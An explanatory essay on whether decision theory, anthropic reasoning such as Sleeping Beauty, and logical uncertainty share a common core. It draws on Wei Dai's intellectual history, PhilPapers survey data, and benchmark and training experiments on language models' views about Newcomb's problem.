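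Dai also saw a problem for AI designs such as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its own program only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The machine's first program contains assumptions about unproved mathematics, even if only implicitly. Unless the machine can prove such an assumption false, it can't prove that dropping the assumption would do no harm, so it keeps the assumption forever. Dai could have arrived at this practical worry about machines without considering anthropic puzzles such as Sleeping Beauty.

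Dai turned to metaphilosophy for several reasons. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, he noticed that people find it hard to define morality without referring to the details of human minds, whereas rationality in decision theory doesn't seem to depend on such details. Both concern what one ought to do, so he wanted to know why they differ. He also suspected that so few people had thought seriously about metaphilosophy that easy discoveries might remain. Later, when he listed the problems he had left behind in decision theory, he knew of no definitive solution to any of them. That is a good reason to try another subject, whether or not the old problems share a core with it.

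In an exchange with Yudkowsky about which philosophical problems count as solved, Dai also said that understanding free will depends on understanding the nature of decisions, which he wasn't sure he did. He thought updateless theories took a step in the right direction by treating decisions as logical facts, but he saw unresolved paradoxes there too. If dependence is a sign of a common core, there is as much reason to include free will in it as there is to include anthropic reasoning.

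### The lists of 2012 and 2023

In June 2012 Dai listed the problems that had motivated updateless decision theory, many of them anthropic. His *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists seven problems that the theory opened or left unsolved. The table gives examples from the first list and all of the second.

| Subject | Motivated the theory (2012) | Opened or left unsolved (2023) |
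|---|---|---|
| Choice | Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma, counterfactual mugging | Causal reasoners who do better among updateless ones; game theory in general |
| Self-location | Sleeping Beauty, the Doomsday argument, the Presumptuous Philosopher | Unstable selfish values; the source of preferences about copies |
| Mathematics | Logical uncertainty | None |
| Choice and self-location | The absent-minded driver | None |
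| Choice and mathematics | None of these examples | Commitment races and logical updatelessness; how humans can reason about logical correlations; counterpossibles |

Dai later said that anthropic reasoning first led him to think in an updateless direction. By 2023, most of the difficulties lay outside anthropic reasoning. Three of the seven problems combine choice with mathematics, none combines self-location with mathematics, and none clearly needs all three subjects. This looks more like two separate links, one between choice and self-location and the other between choice and mathematics, than a single core.

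This shouldn't carry too much weight, because someone else might sort the items differently, for instance by treating selfish values as a problem about choice too. Dai also wasn't certain that his list was complete, and a list of difficulties for a decision theory is bound to include many about decisions.

The item about causal reasoners is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose nine tenths of a population are updateless, the rest follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell who is who. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. The updateless agents cooperate because most of their partners reason as they do, and the causal agents defect. On average they receive:

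- updateless agents: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- causal agents: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

If the updateless agents all defected, they would get only 1 each, so cooperating is still their best policy. But a causal agent who became updateless would do worse. Dai asked why, then, updateless decision theory should count as an advance.

One reply was that you always benefit when other people wrongly believe that their choices are linked to yours. Another was that the game favours whichever group is smaller. Dai pointed out that swapping the group sizes doesn't reverse the result, since a few updateless agents among many causal ones have nobody to exploit. So group size can't be the whole explanation.

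Kosoy thought that all seven problems reduce to two: making sense of the monotonicity principle in infra-Bayesian physicalism, and completing a theory of how infra-Bayesian agents bargain. If she is right, that would be good evidence for something close to a common core. But while explaining the bargaining theory to Dai, she found that some of her earlier claims about it were wrong, and he still regarded most of the problems as wide open.

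### Who first joined all three

The programmer Hal Finney came close to linking anthropic reasoning with decision theory in July 2002, seven years before Dai published his own decision theory. In a message, Finney argued that the self-sampling assumption, a rule for reasoning about which observer one should expect to be, is incorrect. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later said that Finney's ideas were "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT". TDT is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory.

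In a September 2005 discussion with Dai about the link between choice and mathematics, Yudkowsky mentioned academic efforts to extend decision theory to agents that aren't logically omniscient, using "impossible possible worlds", and said he was working on the problem himself. Dai already knew of this research and thought it had produced some formalism but little insight into how people judge conjectures. So neither of them discovered on his own that decision theory has trouble with unproved mathematics.

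The earliest candidate for joining all three is a message Dai sent to the everything-list on 29 March 2006, *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*. Someone had asked whether physical existence differs from mathematical existence. Dai suggested imagining a piece of a mathematical structure as a rational decision maker. Ideally, it would proceed as follows:

1. Identify the structure that corresponds to itself at this moment.
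2. Identify the larger structures that contain it.
3. Decide which of those it cares about.
4. Deduce what each of its options would lead to in each of them.

The first two steps concern self-location, and the last concerns choice. The steps also involve mathematics, but only as something to deduce. In 2009, Dai added the mathematical intuition subroutine for agents that can't carry out the deduction. Dai later called the 2006 message a "proto-UDT", which seems fair.

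Neal's paper on anthropic puzzles appeared the same year, before LessWrong existed, and also touches on all three subjects. But Neal was defending a rule for what observers should believe and didn't propose that the three problems need a joint solution.

In *Is Reality Ugly?* (2008), Yudkowsky discussed logical uncertainty alongside uncertainty about one's location. He wrote that working out what the night sky should look like requires knowing the laws of physics, all their logical consequences, and where in the universe one is standing. His decision theory, however, mainly connected choice with mathematics. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, posted in August 2009, opens with Dai's complaint that Yudkowsky should have said so earlier and saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky acknowledged that anthropic reasoning remained a problem for his theory but not for Dai's.

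Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, dated 13 August 2009, is therefore the best candidate for the work that first joined all three problems. Its agent must use a single procedure to locate itself, choose an output and deal with unproved mathematics. Dai presented the theory as a synthesis of the forum's ideas and a few of his own. Within weeks he told the economist Robin Hanson that anthropic reasoning was just one application of the theory, and that the key missing ingredient was a theory of logical uncertainty.

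The people who worked most closely on the theory disagreed from the beginning about whether its third part was a problem about uncertainty. Dai thought that asking how two programs' outputs are correlated was the same type of question as asking how probable it is that P ≠ NP. Vladimir Nesov, who had devised counterfactual mugging, expected the answer to come from a logical theory of how processes interact, and doubted that probability had any fundamental role in it.

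By then several of them were also corresponding elsewhere. In May 2009 Yudkowsky replied on a small discussion list to *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009), which was partly a response to Demski. That August, in *self-referential probability theory*, Demski told Nesov that his own project needed a way to handle mathematical uncertainty. Unlike Dai, he had come to the problem through logic, but the two men were already reading each other's writing. So when Demski and Garrabrant presented the three problems as parts of embedded agency a decade later, they weren't independently confirming what Dai had noticed.

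### Discoveries made elsewhere

The game theorists are a much better case. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein say they wanted to expose major problems in the standard model of decisions with imperfect recall. They were concerned with forgetful players, not with cosmology or copied minds. The paper's reference list dates Rubinstein's first notice of the work to December 1995, more than two years before Dai's message on probability and decision theory. Aumann and colleagues denied there was any paradox, but neither side could assess the driver's choice without asking where he should think he is.

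The game theorists found the link without Dai, but he had the benefit of their example. He counted the absent-minded driver among the problems that had motivated his theory. A month after publishing the theory, he presented the problem to LessWrong, using the paper by Aumann and colleagues because it was shorter and more straightforward than the original paper.

Philosophers linked the same two problems through betting. Hitchcock, Draper and Pust, and Briggs were arguing about whether a bookmaker could exploit Sleeping Beauty, and found that the answer depended on her decision theory. In a doctoral dissertation at MIT, Briggs asked more generally how closely the theory of belief is tied to decision theory, ethics and metaphysics. These philosophers knew one another's work, so their findings don't count as three separate discoveries, but the philosophers were answering a different question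 from the game theorists.

Choosing whole policies also has an independent history. The *Timeline of decision theory* notes that David Gauthier recommended it in 1994, that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004, and that Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010. It also mentions Joshua Von Korff, who by 2007 had a method that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but ignores merely statistical connections, such as a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Although Elga had introduced many philosophers to Sleeping Beauty, the infinite problem involves no copies or forgetting. This suggests that updateless choice is a natural idea for people with various concerns, and that they can arrive at it without anthropic puzzles.

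The work on logical omniscience began with a problem about betting. In 1967 Savage pointed out that his theory required anyone betting on a remote digit of pi to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He suspected that allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox. Hacking responded with a more realistic theory of personal probability. So philosophers were already connecting choice with unproved mathematics two years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. But Savage's bettor needs the digit only as information for placing the bet. In his example, the digit doesn't depend on the bet, and the bettor doesn't have to ask what would follow from an impossible choice.

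Two later papers moved further from decisions, and neither relied on Newcomb's problem or Sleeping Beauty. Daniel Garber's 1983 paper was about how old evidence can support a new theory. He let a scientist be uncertain whether a theory implies a known observation, so that discovering the implication could raise the scientist's confidence in the theory. Haim Gaifman's 2004 paper assigned probabilities to arithmetical statements for reasoners with limited resources, who enforce consistency only within a restricted set of statements.

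In 1997 Joseph Halpern and Adam Grove published a paper on the expected value of games with absent-minded players. Halpern and Riccardo Pucella later compared four ways of modelling reasoners who aren't logically omniscient. Halpern had the knowledge to connect the two subjects, but treated them in separate papers. This suggests that an expert can make progress on both without feeling forced to combine them, though one example can't show that there was no connection to find.

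### How far the history can be trusted

Independent discovery therefore gives good support to the link between choice and self-location, and much less to the other two links. Savage found that choice needs probabilities for unproved mathematics, but nobody doubts that, and choice and mathematical uncertainty could still be separate subjects. Outside Dai's circle, little besides Neal's digit-of-pi example supports the link between self-location and mathematics.

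Dai's route is weak evidence for anything further, because readers hear about the person whoiled such a path to an interesting theory, not about those who stopped earlier or went elsewhere. Anyone who keeps asking where a subject comes from will pass through more basic subjects. Dai once said that decision theory ought to attract anyone with intellectual interests, through much the same chain of questions that he later followed to metaphilosophy. He wondered why so few people got to the end, and whether he was "just a freak" in his tendency to go meta. One reader answered that going meta takes resources that people could use on the problem in front of them. Another proposed a similar chain that starts with whether an action is right and ends in confusion about cognitive science, metaphysics and cosmology.

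LessWrong attracts people with the same taste. Its members enjoyed puzzles about predictors and copies, though Dai complained that few of them worked on the theory. People on a forum like that will find connections among foundational problems more often than a random group of researchers would, whether the connections are deep or shallow, and they will remember the ones they find.

Dai himself also still treats the problems as distinct. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, his November 2025 list of issues he has tried to make clearer to other people, has separate entries for probability theory, decision theory and metaphilosophy. Logical uncertainty appears in an entry about how it interacts with bargaining.

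## Surveys of philosophers and tests of language models

If a single ability underlies decision theory, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty, people who reason well about one should tend to reason well about the other two. The historical record can't show whether this is true, because it covers few researchers and many of them read one another's work. Surveys of philosophers and tests of language models provide far more answers to compare.

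Most of these answers are opinions, though, so they don't measure skill. Someone who answers "one third" to the Sleeping Beauty problem may have worked through Elga's argument or may have heard it from a friend, and a two-boxer may understand evidential decision theory better than most one-boxers. To test whether skills in these areas are correlated, researchers need questions with right answers.

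### What philosophers answered

In late 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the PhilPapers survey, and 1,785 of them finished it. Everyone saw Newcomb's problem. Sleeping Beauty was one of 60 extra questions, each compulsory for a random sixth of the respondents and optional for the rest. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the following percentages, which leave out anyone who skipped a problem or didn't know it well enough:

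| Problem | First answer | Second answer | Other | People counted | Skipped or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box, 31% | Two boxes, 39% | 31% | 1,071 | 714 |
| Sleeping Beauty | One third, 28% | One half, 19% | 54% | 429 | 702 |

Of the philosophers who chose a side, 56% took both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 60% answered one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and the theorems about forgetful agents pair that theory with answering one third, but these totals don't show whether the typical philosopher holds both views. Even if exactly the same people had answered both questions, the share who gave both answers could be anywhere from 16% to 56%. It would be about 34% if the two opinions were independent.

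A correlation between answers on Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty would narrow this down, but *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) doesn't report one. It lists the strongest correlations between answers, with each respondent scored from −2 for rejecting an answer to 2 for accepting it. All of these correlations are at least 0.35 in one direction or the other, so any link between opinions on the two problems is probably weaker than that. By comparison, the correlation between believing that one would survive a teletransporter and believing that one would survive the replacement of one's brain by a digital copy is 0.65.

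Bourget and Chalmers also drew a diagram that groups answers by how closely they correlate. One-boxing appears next to the view that "ought" implies "can". Thirding is 23 places away, next to the view that two people with the same evidence can't rationally disagree. One-boxing and thirding are therefore not each other's closest match, since they would then be side by side.

None of this measures skill. The survey does show who specialises in the subject, but that is only a rough substitute. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post about the findings, 73% of 48 decision theorists took both boxes and 21% took one. Bourget and Chalmers list this among the largest differences they found between specialists and other philosophers. They warn that the figures don't show whether the specialists are right, and that people's views may influence what they specialise in. A student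 who finds two-boxing obvious, for example, may be more comfortable in a field where most people agree.

Familiarity with the literature could also explain some patterns that look philosophical. Among respondents who favoured virtue ethics, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by 112 to 100. Their ethics may explain this, since virtue ethicists ask what kind of person to be, and the kind of person who takes one box ends up rich. But they may also have read less of the work that defends two-boxing.

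Opinion on Newcomb's problem hardly changed between 2009 and 2020. Among respondents in comparable departments, including those who skipped the question, the share of one-boxers went from 21.3% to 20.1% and the share of two-boxers from 31.4% to 31.2%. Sleeping Beauty was new to the survey in 2020, so we can't yet tell whether opinions on the two problems shift together.

### People outside philosophy

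*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* looked for a link between Newcomb's problem and future bias, which is the preference for having good experiences ahead of one and bad experiences behind. Future bias is an attitude that depends on where one is in time, though not a belief about where one is, so it comes closer to self-location than most things people have compared with Newcomb's problem. There was also reason to expect a link, because two-boxers say that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and people with future bias often say something similar about a past pain, that it no longer matters because it is over.

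Participants chose whether to refuse $1,000, knowing that a machine had already paid them $1 million if it had predicted that they would refuse. They also imagined waking up unable to remember whether they had taken a pill that causes pain or pleasure, and said whether they would rather learn that they had already taken it or still had to. In the first experiment, 40% of two-boxers (those who took the $1,000) and 36% of one-boxers (those who refused it) were future-biased, compared with 38% and 42% in the second. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

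This is only weak evidence that the two attitudes are unrelated. The researchers excluded about 70% of their recruits for failing attention and comprehension checks, which left only 15 two-boxers in the first experiment and 31 one-boxers in the second. With groups this small, the experiments could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

The answers were unstable, which is the more important result for anyone who wants to compare opinions. In the first experiment 85% of participants took one box, while in the second 66% took both. The second description of the problem added a sentence explaining that the machine collects its information beforehand. Participants in the second experiment also had to work out what they would receive if the machine was wrong, whereas those in the first had considered only cases where it was right. The researchers also recruited the two groups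 through different websites. They suspect that the extra questions about what participants would receive mattered most, because Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had used a similar description of a predicting computer in 1992 and still found that 65% of 40 people took one box.

If a few changes can move the result by 50 percentage points, a correlation between answers to Newcomb's problem and answers to another puzzle may depend mostly on the wording of the two puzzles.

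The same experiments show that people can give the causal decision theorist's answer without drawing the distinction that causal decision theorists use to defend it. Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce distinguish what a person should choose from what they should hope to learn they chose. They say that a two-boxer should still be glad to learn that they had taken one box, because they would then almost certainly be rich. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking the next morning with no memory of their choice, and to say what they would prefer to learn. Only 5 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment hoped to learn that they had taken one box.

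### Scoring models on skill

Researchers can ask a language model hundreds of questions, repeat them and change one word at a time, which would be difficult in a survey of philosophers. In December 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions for such tests. They found that models which reasoned better about these questions were more likely to take one box, as were models that scored higher on general tests.

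The successor to that dataset, DTBench, comes from a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing. A scored question might ask what a causal decision theorist would do when playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, while an attitude question might ask what the model itself would do. One-boxers and two-boxers should give the same answer to the scored question. A second expert checked every answer. Random guessing scores 40% on the 407 scored questions.

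This separates skill from opinion much better than a survey can. But DTBench covers only situations in which one agent's decision gives information about what similar agents do, so even a perfect score isn't direct evidence of how well a model would handle the Sleeping Beauty problem or uncertainty about a distant digit of pi.

In August 2026 the same team combined DTBench with two broader tests. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, define conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions where there is little evidence and no practical way to check the answer, so that one has to rely heavily on argument. That is close to Dai's description of philosophy as what people do with questions that have no established method. The index has three parts:

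| Test | What the model does | Items counted | Weight | Estimated best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a stated position | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that ought to fit together | 567 consistency checks | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers scored questions about Newcomb-like problems | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

The best possible score on the index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August, at 73.6.

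LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is the closest thing to a test of general philosophical skill. It covers positions in decision theory, philosophy and the risks of AI. Experts often dispute the conclusions in these subjects, so it makes sense to rate how good each argument is instead. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and those of human experts, multiplied by 100.

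Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a model does well largely by judging arguments as she does. However, between four and six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and they agreed with one another much more than they agreed with the models. This suggests the ratings reflect more than one person's taste, though people who work on the same subjects may share the same tastes.

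Cooper and colleagues don't report how scores on the three tests correlate. Those correlations would be especially useful, because if the tests measure a single ability, models that are good at Newcomb-like problems should also be good at judging arguments. But even a high correlation would be hard to interpret, because scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Newer models do better on everything, so any two tests would correlate across models for that reason alone.

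Some companies' strongest general models are not their best on the index. Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash each led its company's models on many outside tests, but another model from the same company scored higher on the index. Cooper and colleagues give no reason for this.

Decision theory can't explain much of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. On a scale where guessing counts as zero, a perfect model would score about three points higher, which would add less than one point to the index because DTBench makes up only a fifth of it. Any gap larger than that must come from judging arguments or from consistency. When Fable 5 refused a question, the team used Opus 5's answer, which would tend to bring the two scores closer together.

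This may be because companies train models heavily on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result, and this training helps less with judging arguments. Cooper and colleagues say more generally that models are typically worse at work nobody can verify. If this explanation is right, reasoning about Newcomb-like problems and judging philosophical arguments are at least partly separate skills. But small gaps between models could also be due to chance, since Opus 5's score alone has a margin of error of 2.1 points.

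### Skill and the rejection of causal decision theory

To compare skill with opinion, the DTBench team also correlated how often each model rejected the causal answer on the attitude questions with three other variables. One was the model's score on TextArena, a measure of general ability.

| Correlation of rejecting CDT with | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on DTBench's skill questions | 0.97 | 0.55 |
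| Score on TextArena | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models) | 0.45 |

Among Claude models, skill at decision theory accounts for about 94% of the variation in how often they reject CDT, compared with about 30% among OpenAI's models. These percentages are squared correlations, which give the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. The unsquared correlation across all companies' models is 0.8, and leaving out Claude lowers it only to 0.78.

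In the PhilPapers survey, specialists in decision theory take two boxes more often than other philosophers do, whereas Claude models that are better at decision theory lean more towards one-boxing. This makes it harder for a one-boxer to argue that better reasoners reject causal decision theory. Expertise cannot be leading both groups towards the truth about Newcomb's problem, so something else that comes with expertise is probably affecting opinion in at least one of them.

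An obvious possible explanation for the correlation among Claude models is time. Each new model is more capable in general, better at decision theory and less favourable to CDT than the last, and such trends could produce a high correlation even between otherwise unrelated traits. TextArena and DTBench scores have a correlation of 0.98 among Claude models, so we can't tell from these figures whether rejecting CDT goes with skill at decision theory or with general ability.

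Stronger models are better at working out which answer evidential decision theory recommends, but this doesn't fully explain why they lean towards that answer. The team tested whether all models could share the same bias towards the theory and differ only in this skill. They grouped questions about the same scenario and found that general ability still predicted a model's attitude after allowing for its score on the skill questions about that scenario.

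Other evidence suggests that some models have trouble identifying the causal answer. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, used a program to vary the wording of Newcomb-like problems and collected 5,760 answers. On average, models supported EDT 84% of the time. They scored 93.8% on questions about EDT but only 48.7% on questions about CDT. A model that often can't identify what CDT recommends hasn't rejected the theory for good reasons, even if its opinion matches that of someone who has.

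Models may also give similar answers because they were trained on similar text. People on LessWrong have written a great deal in favour of one-boxing, and companies train models on text from the internet. Some companies may also train their models on the output of other companies' models, which would spread one model's answers to the rest. Answers against CDT from dozens of models could then amount to a few independent sources, or even one. The OpenAI figures are evidence against the idea that every company's models develop in the same way, but not against the influence of shared text, because companies may use the same text in different amounts.

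The attitude questions also have faults. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic published about Claude Opus 4.7, discusses one in which a user called Alice has written a program to train an AI agent. The assistant notices that the training will make the agent behave more as CDT recommends, and the question is whether it must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no in all four runs, which counts as the causal answer. But someone who rejects CDT could easily say no too, because they think an assistant has no duty to mention such things. A few questions like this among 130 make the measurement slightly less accurate.

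DTBench also doesn't usually separate EDT from functional or updateless decision theory, because the three agree about most of its problems. When asked directly which theory is right, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in all 100 runs. That theory recommends taking one box, but one tester found that Fable 5 took both under a standard prompt, and took one only when told to ignore what most philosophers think. Because its choices sometimes contradict the theory it endorses, Fable 5 doesn't have a single opinion on decision theory to correlate with other views.

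### Seven models with the same two answers

jacktlab, in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, had already found that the leading models all took one box, and warned that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons. Early in 2026 another informal check added Sleeping Beauty. The tester asked four American models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese ones (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) for their personal answers to both problems. All seven took one box and answered one third.

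Because all seven models gave the same pair of answers, the result can't show whether the two answers are correlated. Testing that would require some models to be halfers or two-boxers, to see whether the models that differed on one problem also differed on the other. One would expect seven identical pairs from a common ability, from common training text or from a tendency to repeat whichever answer is most popular online.

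The combination is also slightly odd for a skilled reasoner. If the models take one box because they follow evidential decision theory, answering one third should make them overpay for tickets on the coin, as the evidential thirder does. They could avoid this by choosing policies updatelessly, or by denying that their probability determines how they should bet. The tester didn't offer them any bets, so nobody knows whether the two answers come from one coherent view.

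A follow-up question gives a better idea of how differently the models reason. The tester replaced the million dollars with $1,001. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected payoffs become:

- one box: p × $1,001
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001

One-boxing is now better only if p is above about 0.9995. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of about $991 and taking both about $1,010, so even an evidential decision theorist should take both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek, got roughly these numbers and still took one box. Claude also stayed with one box, but it treated the predictor as reliable enough that one box would yield $1,001 and both would yield $1,000. Those figures are correct if the predictor never errs.

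These models agreed completely on the original problem, but Grok's answer to the new version contradicted its own arithmetic. A survey of opinions would have recorded Grok as a firm one-boxer and DeepSeek as wavering, although DeepSeek had reasoned better.

The check was small, and its results depended on its wording. The models' stated confidence changed between attempts, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer when the tester asked again. Claude could also come to favour the double-halfer position, with 55% confidence, after some prompting and reading a series of posts that argued for it.

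### Changing a model's opinion by training

Correlations among existing models have too many possible explanations. A 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, avoids some of them by deliberately changing one thing. The researchers trained the model on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

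For each prompt, the model made 16 attempts, and the researchers scored every attempt by its average result against the other 15. Suppose half of them cooperate. Then the average scores are:

- cooperators, who meet 7 cooperators and 8 defectors: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) ÷ 15 = −0.07
- defectors, who meet 8 cooperators and 7 defectors: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.07

The training strengthened whatever reasoning had led to above-average scores, so it favoured defection. This happens with any mixture of cooperators and defectors, even though 16 cooperators would get 1 point each and 16 defectors would get nothing.

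After 70 rounds, the researchers asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin in such a dilemma, the original model answered yes in none of 20 runs and the trained model in 18. But mentioning LessWrong was enough to bring back the old opinion. When asked whether the forum recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, neither version ever answered yes.

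Rewarding the model for defecting in a narrow set of games changed what it said about an abstract philosophical question, even though nobody had given it a new argument for CDT. Companies are unlikely to train their models on this exact game, and the researchers chose a setting that would make the effect easy to observe, but the experiment shows that opinions about decision theory can come from training that has nothing to do with evaluating arguments. A company that rewarded its models for working well with copies of themselves might produce one-boxers in the same way.

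### The missing third problem

None of these tests covers logical uncertainty. The closest of the PhilPapers survey's 100 questions is about whether the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, has a definite truth value. That concerns mathematical truth, not how confident to be in a statement one hasn't proved. DTBench covers only Newcomb-like choice. LMCA could include an argument about logical uncertainty, but it has no separate score for the subject.

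ACCoRD, the consistency test, comes closest to testing logical uncertainty. It checks, for example, that a model doesn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A when different copies of the model answer the two questions. A logical inductor has to learn to avoid this kind of mistake, because a trader could make money from it. But ACCoRD's questions are about conceptual issues, not unfinished calculations, and consistency is only part of what logical uncertainty requires. A model that gave each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of one tenth would be consistent, but so would a model that was certain every distant digit is a 3.

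Mathematical ability isn't a substitute, because finding a proof is a different skill from judging how likely a statement is before anyone has one.

### A test that could tell one ability from several

A proper test would need scored questions on all three problems. DTBench already has scored questions on decision theory, but the best models get so close to a perfect score that harder ones would be needed. Many questions about Sleeping Beauty have agreed answers, even though philosophers disagree about her own answer. For example, a test could ask what probability a follower of Lewis gives heads after learning that it is Monday (two thirds), or the highest price worth paying for a ticket on tails, as judged on Sunday by someone who adds up Beauty's winnings (also two thirds).

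To test logical uncertainty, researchers could ask a model for the probabilities of a thousand mathematical statements that it has no time to work out, then calculate which are true. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements it gave a probability of 70% should be true. They could also check whether it raises its probability that an unknown digit is 7 from one in ten to one in five when it learns that the digit is odd. The questions would have to be new, so that the model couldn't remember the answers, and each would need several wordings.

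Then comes the problem of general ability. Suppose skill at choice and skill at self-location each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. They would then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, even if nothing else connected them. If the observed correlation is r, the part that general ability doesn't explain is

(r − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81).

This is called a partial correlation. An observed correlation of 0.81 would give a partial correlation of zero, and one of 0.90 would give about 0.47. So a high observed correlation could be worthless as evidence, and one would need to test many models to distinguish 0.81 from 0.90. Ten versions of Claude wouldn't count as ten independent cases, and neither would models trained on one another's output.

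The test should also include unrelated philosophy, such as arguments about art or personal identity. If the three problems depend on a general philosophical ability, scores on them should correlate with scores on these other subjects even after controlling for the models' general ability. If the three problems all need the same missing theory of agents, scores on them should correlate with one another but not especially with scores on the philosophy of art. If the links between the problems are mostly a habit of one community, the correlations should be strongest in models trained on the most writing from that community. If the problems share the false idealisation of an agent outside the world, no clear prediction follows, because replacing that idealisation could as easily take several skills as one.

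Training offers a more direct test than correlation, as the experiment with Kimi suggests. Researchers could train copies of one model, each on scored questions about one of the three problems, and see whether they improve on the other two. A second set of copies would get the same amount of training on unrelated puzzles, to control for the effect of practising careful reasoning in general. If decision theory depends on the theory of belief but not the other way round, practice with self-location and mathematical uncertainty should improve choices more than practice with choices improves beliefs. If one ability covers all three problems, training on any one should improve the other two.

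The training must reward correct answers to scored questions, not one-boxing or thirding. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether they had taught a model to reason or only changed the positions it gives, as happened with Kimi.
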